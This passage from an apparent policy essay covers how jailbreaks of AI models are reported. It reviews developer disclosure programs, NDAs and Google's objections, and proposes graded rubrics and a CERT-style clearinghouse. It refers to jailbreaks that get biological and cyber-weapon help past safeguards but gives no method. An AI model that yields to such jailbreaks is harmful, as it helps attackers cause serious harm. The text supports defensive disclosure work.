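The six cases above are a biased sample. Four come from FAR.AI, which campaigns for stronger safeguards and does testing for developers, or from the essay Gleave co-wrote. The CAISI case became public partly because it reflected well on everyone involved. OpenAI had fixed the flaws quickly, and NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, cited the companies' accounts as examples of concrete security improvements. A similar flaw that took six months to fix would have been less likely to appear in a company blog post.

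### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Most developers have no safe official way for someone outside a bounty program to report a jailbreak for biological weapons. Posting it online could help an attacker before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams, which most researchers can't do.

Anthropic's new program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. But the program doesn't pay submitters, and it doesn't cover biology or chemistry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of the government's intervention in June rather than because cyber was the greater risk.

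Google objects in principle to disclosure programs for jailbreaks. It argues that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and asks people to use the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgment and can't track the report. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, and Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee action. Neither provides a way to describe a method that works on many requests.

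Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's work on Fable 5 partly supports them, since it trained a classifier against the technique Amazon reported in less than three weeks. But the classifier also blocked harmless work more often, which partly supports Google.

Software companies often promise a fix within 90 days. Google's argument is a good reason not to make that promise, but it doesn't justify refusing detailed reports. A problem that takes years to solve is easier to work on with examples, and a company can acknowledge a report without promising when it will have a fix.

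Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may fear creating written evidence that a court could use to show negligence. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive, but the essay has no direct evidence that the incentive explains any particular company's silence.

### Published rubrics and an independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change their NDAs and reporting programs now. NDAs would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They could also inform governments and any other company whose models had the same weakness. Reporting programs would run all year and cover more kinds of harm.

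Developers would also publish a grading rubric detailed enough for a specialist to judge whether a finding qualified as severe. If a researcher disputed the grade, an independent expert would ideally review it. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. The appeal is probably more important than the rubric, because a rubric wouldn't do much if the company could ignore it.

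For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and give the developers a limited time to fix it. It would then help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund supported by the companies, and report how quickly each developer responded.

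This is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities that affect several companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part. In 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far cybersecurity disclosure methods could work for AI safeguards.

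CNAS would have the government handle jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would assess them, and officials would meet monthly with developers to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The government's response would depend on severity, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. An agency has more power than an independent body to make a company act, but researchers abroad may prefer to report to an independent body. The June dispute over Fable 5 also showed that the government can have its own conflict with a developer.

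Either arrangement would create a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. A waiting period also does little for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. For a model like Kimi, the clearinghouse could warn other developers and companies that host the model, but publishing the method would remain dangerous indefinitely.

The proposed statistics on frequency, severity and repair time would show how a developer responds to jailbreaks, but not why its testers missed them. To show that, the clearinghouse would also need to record the model version, type of harm and attack surface involved in each jailbreak, and whether the developer had tested that combination before release. It could publish these details without revealing how the jailbreak works.
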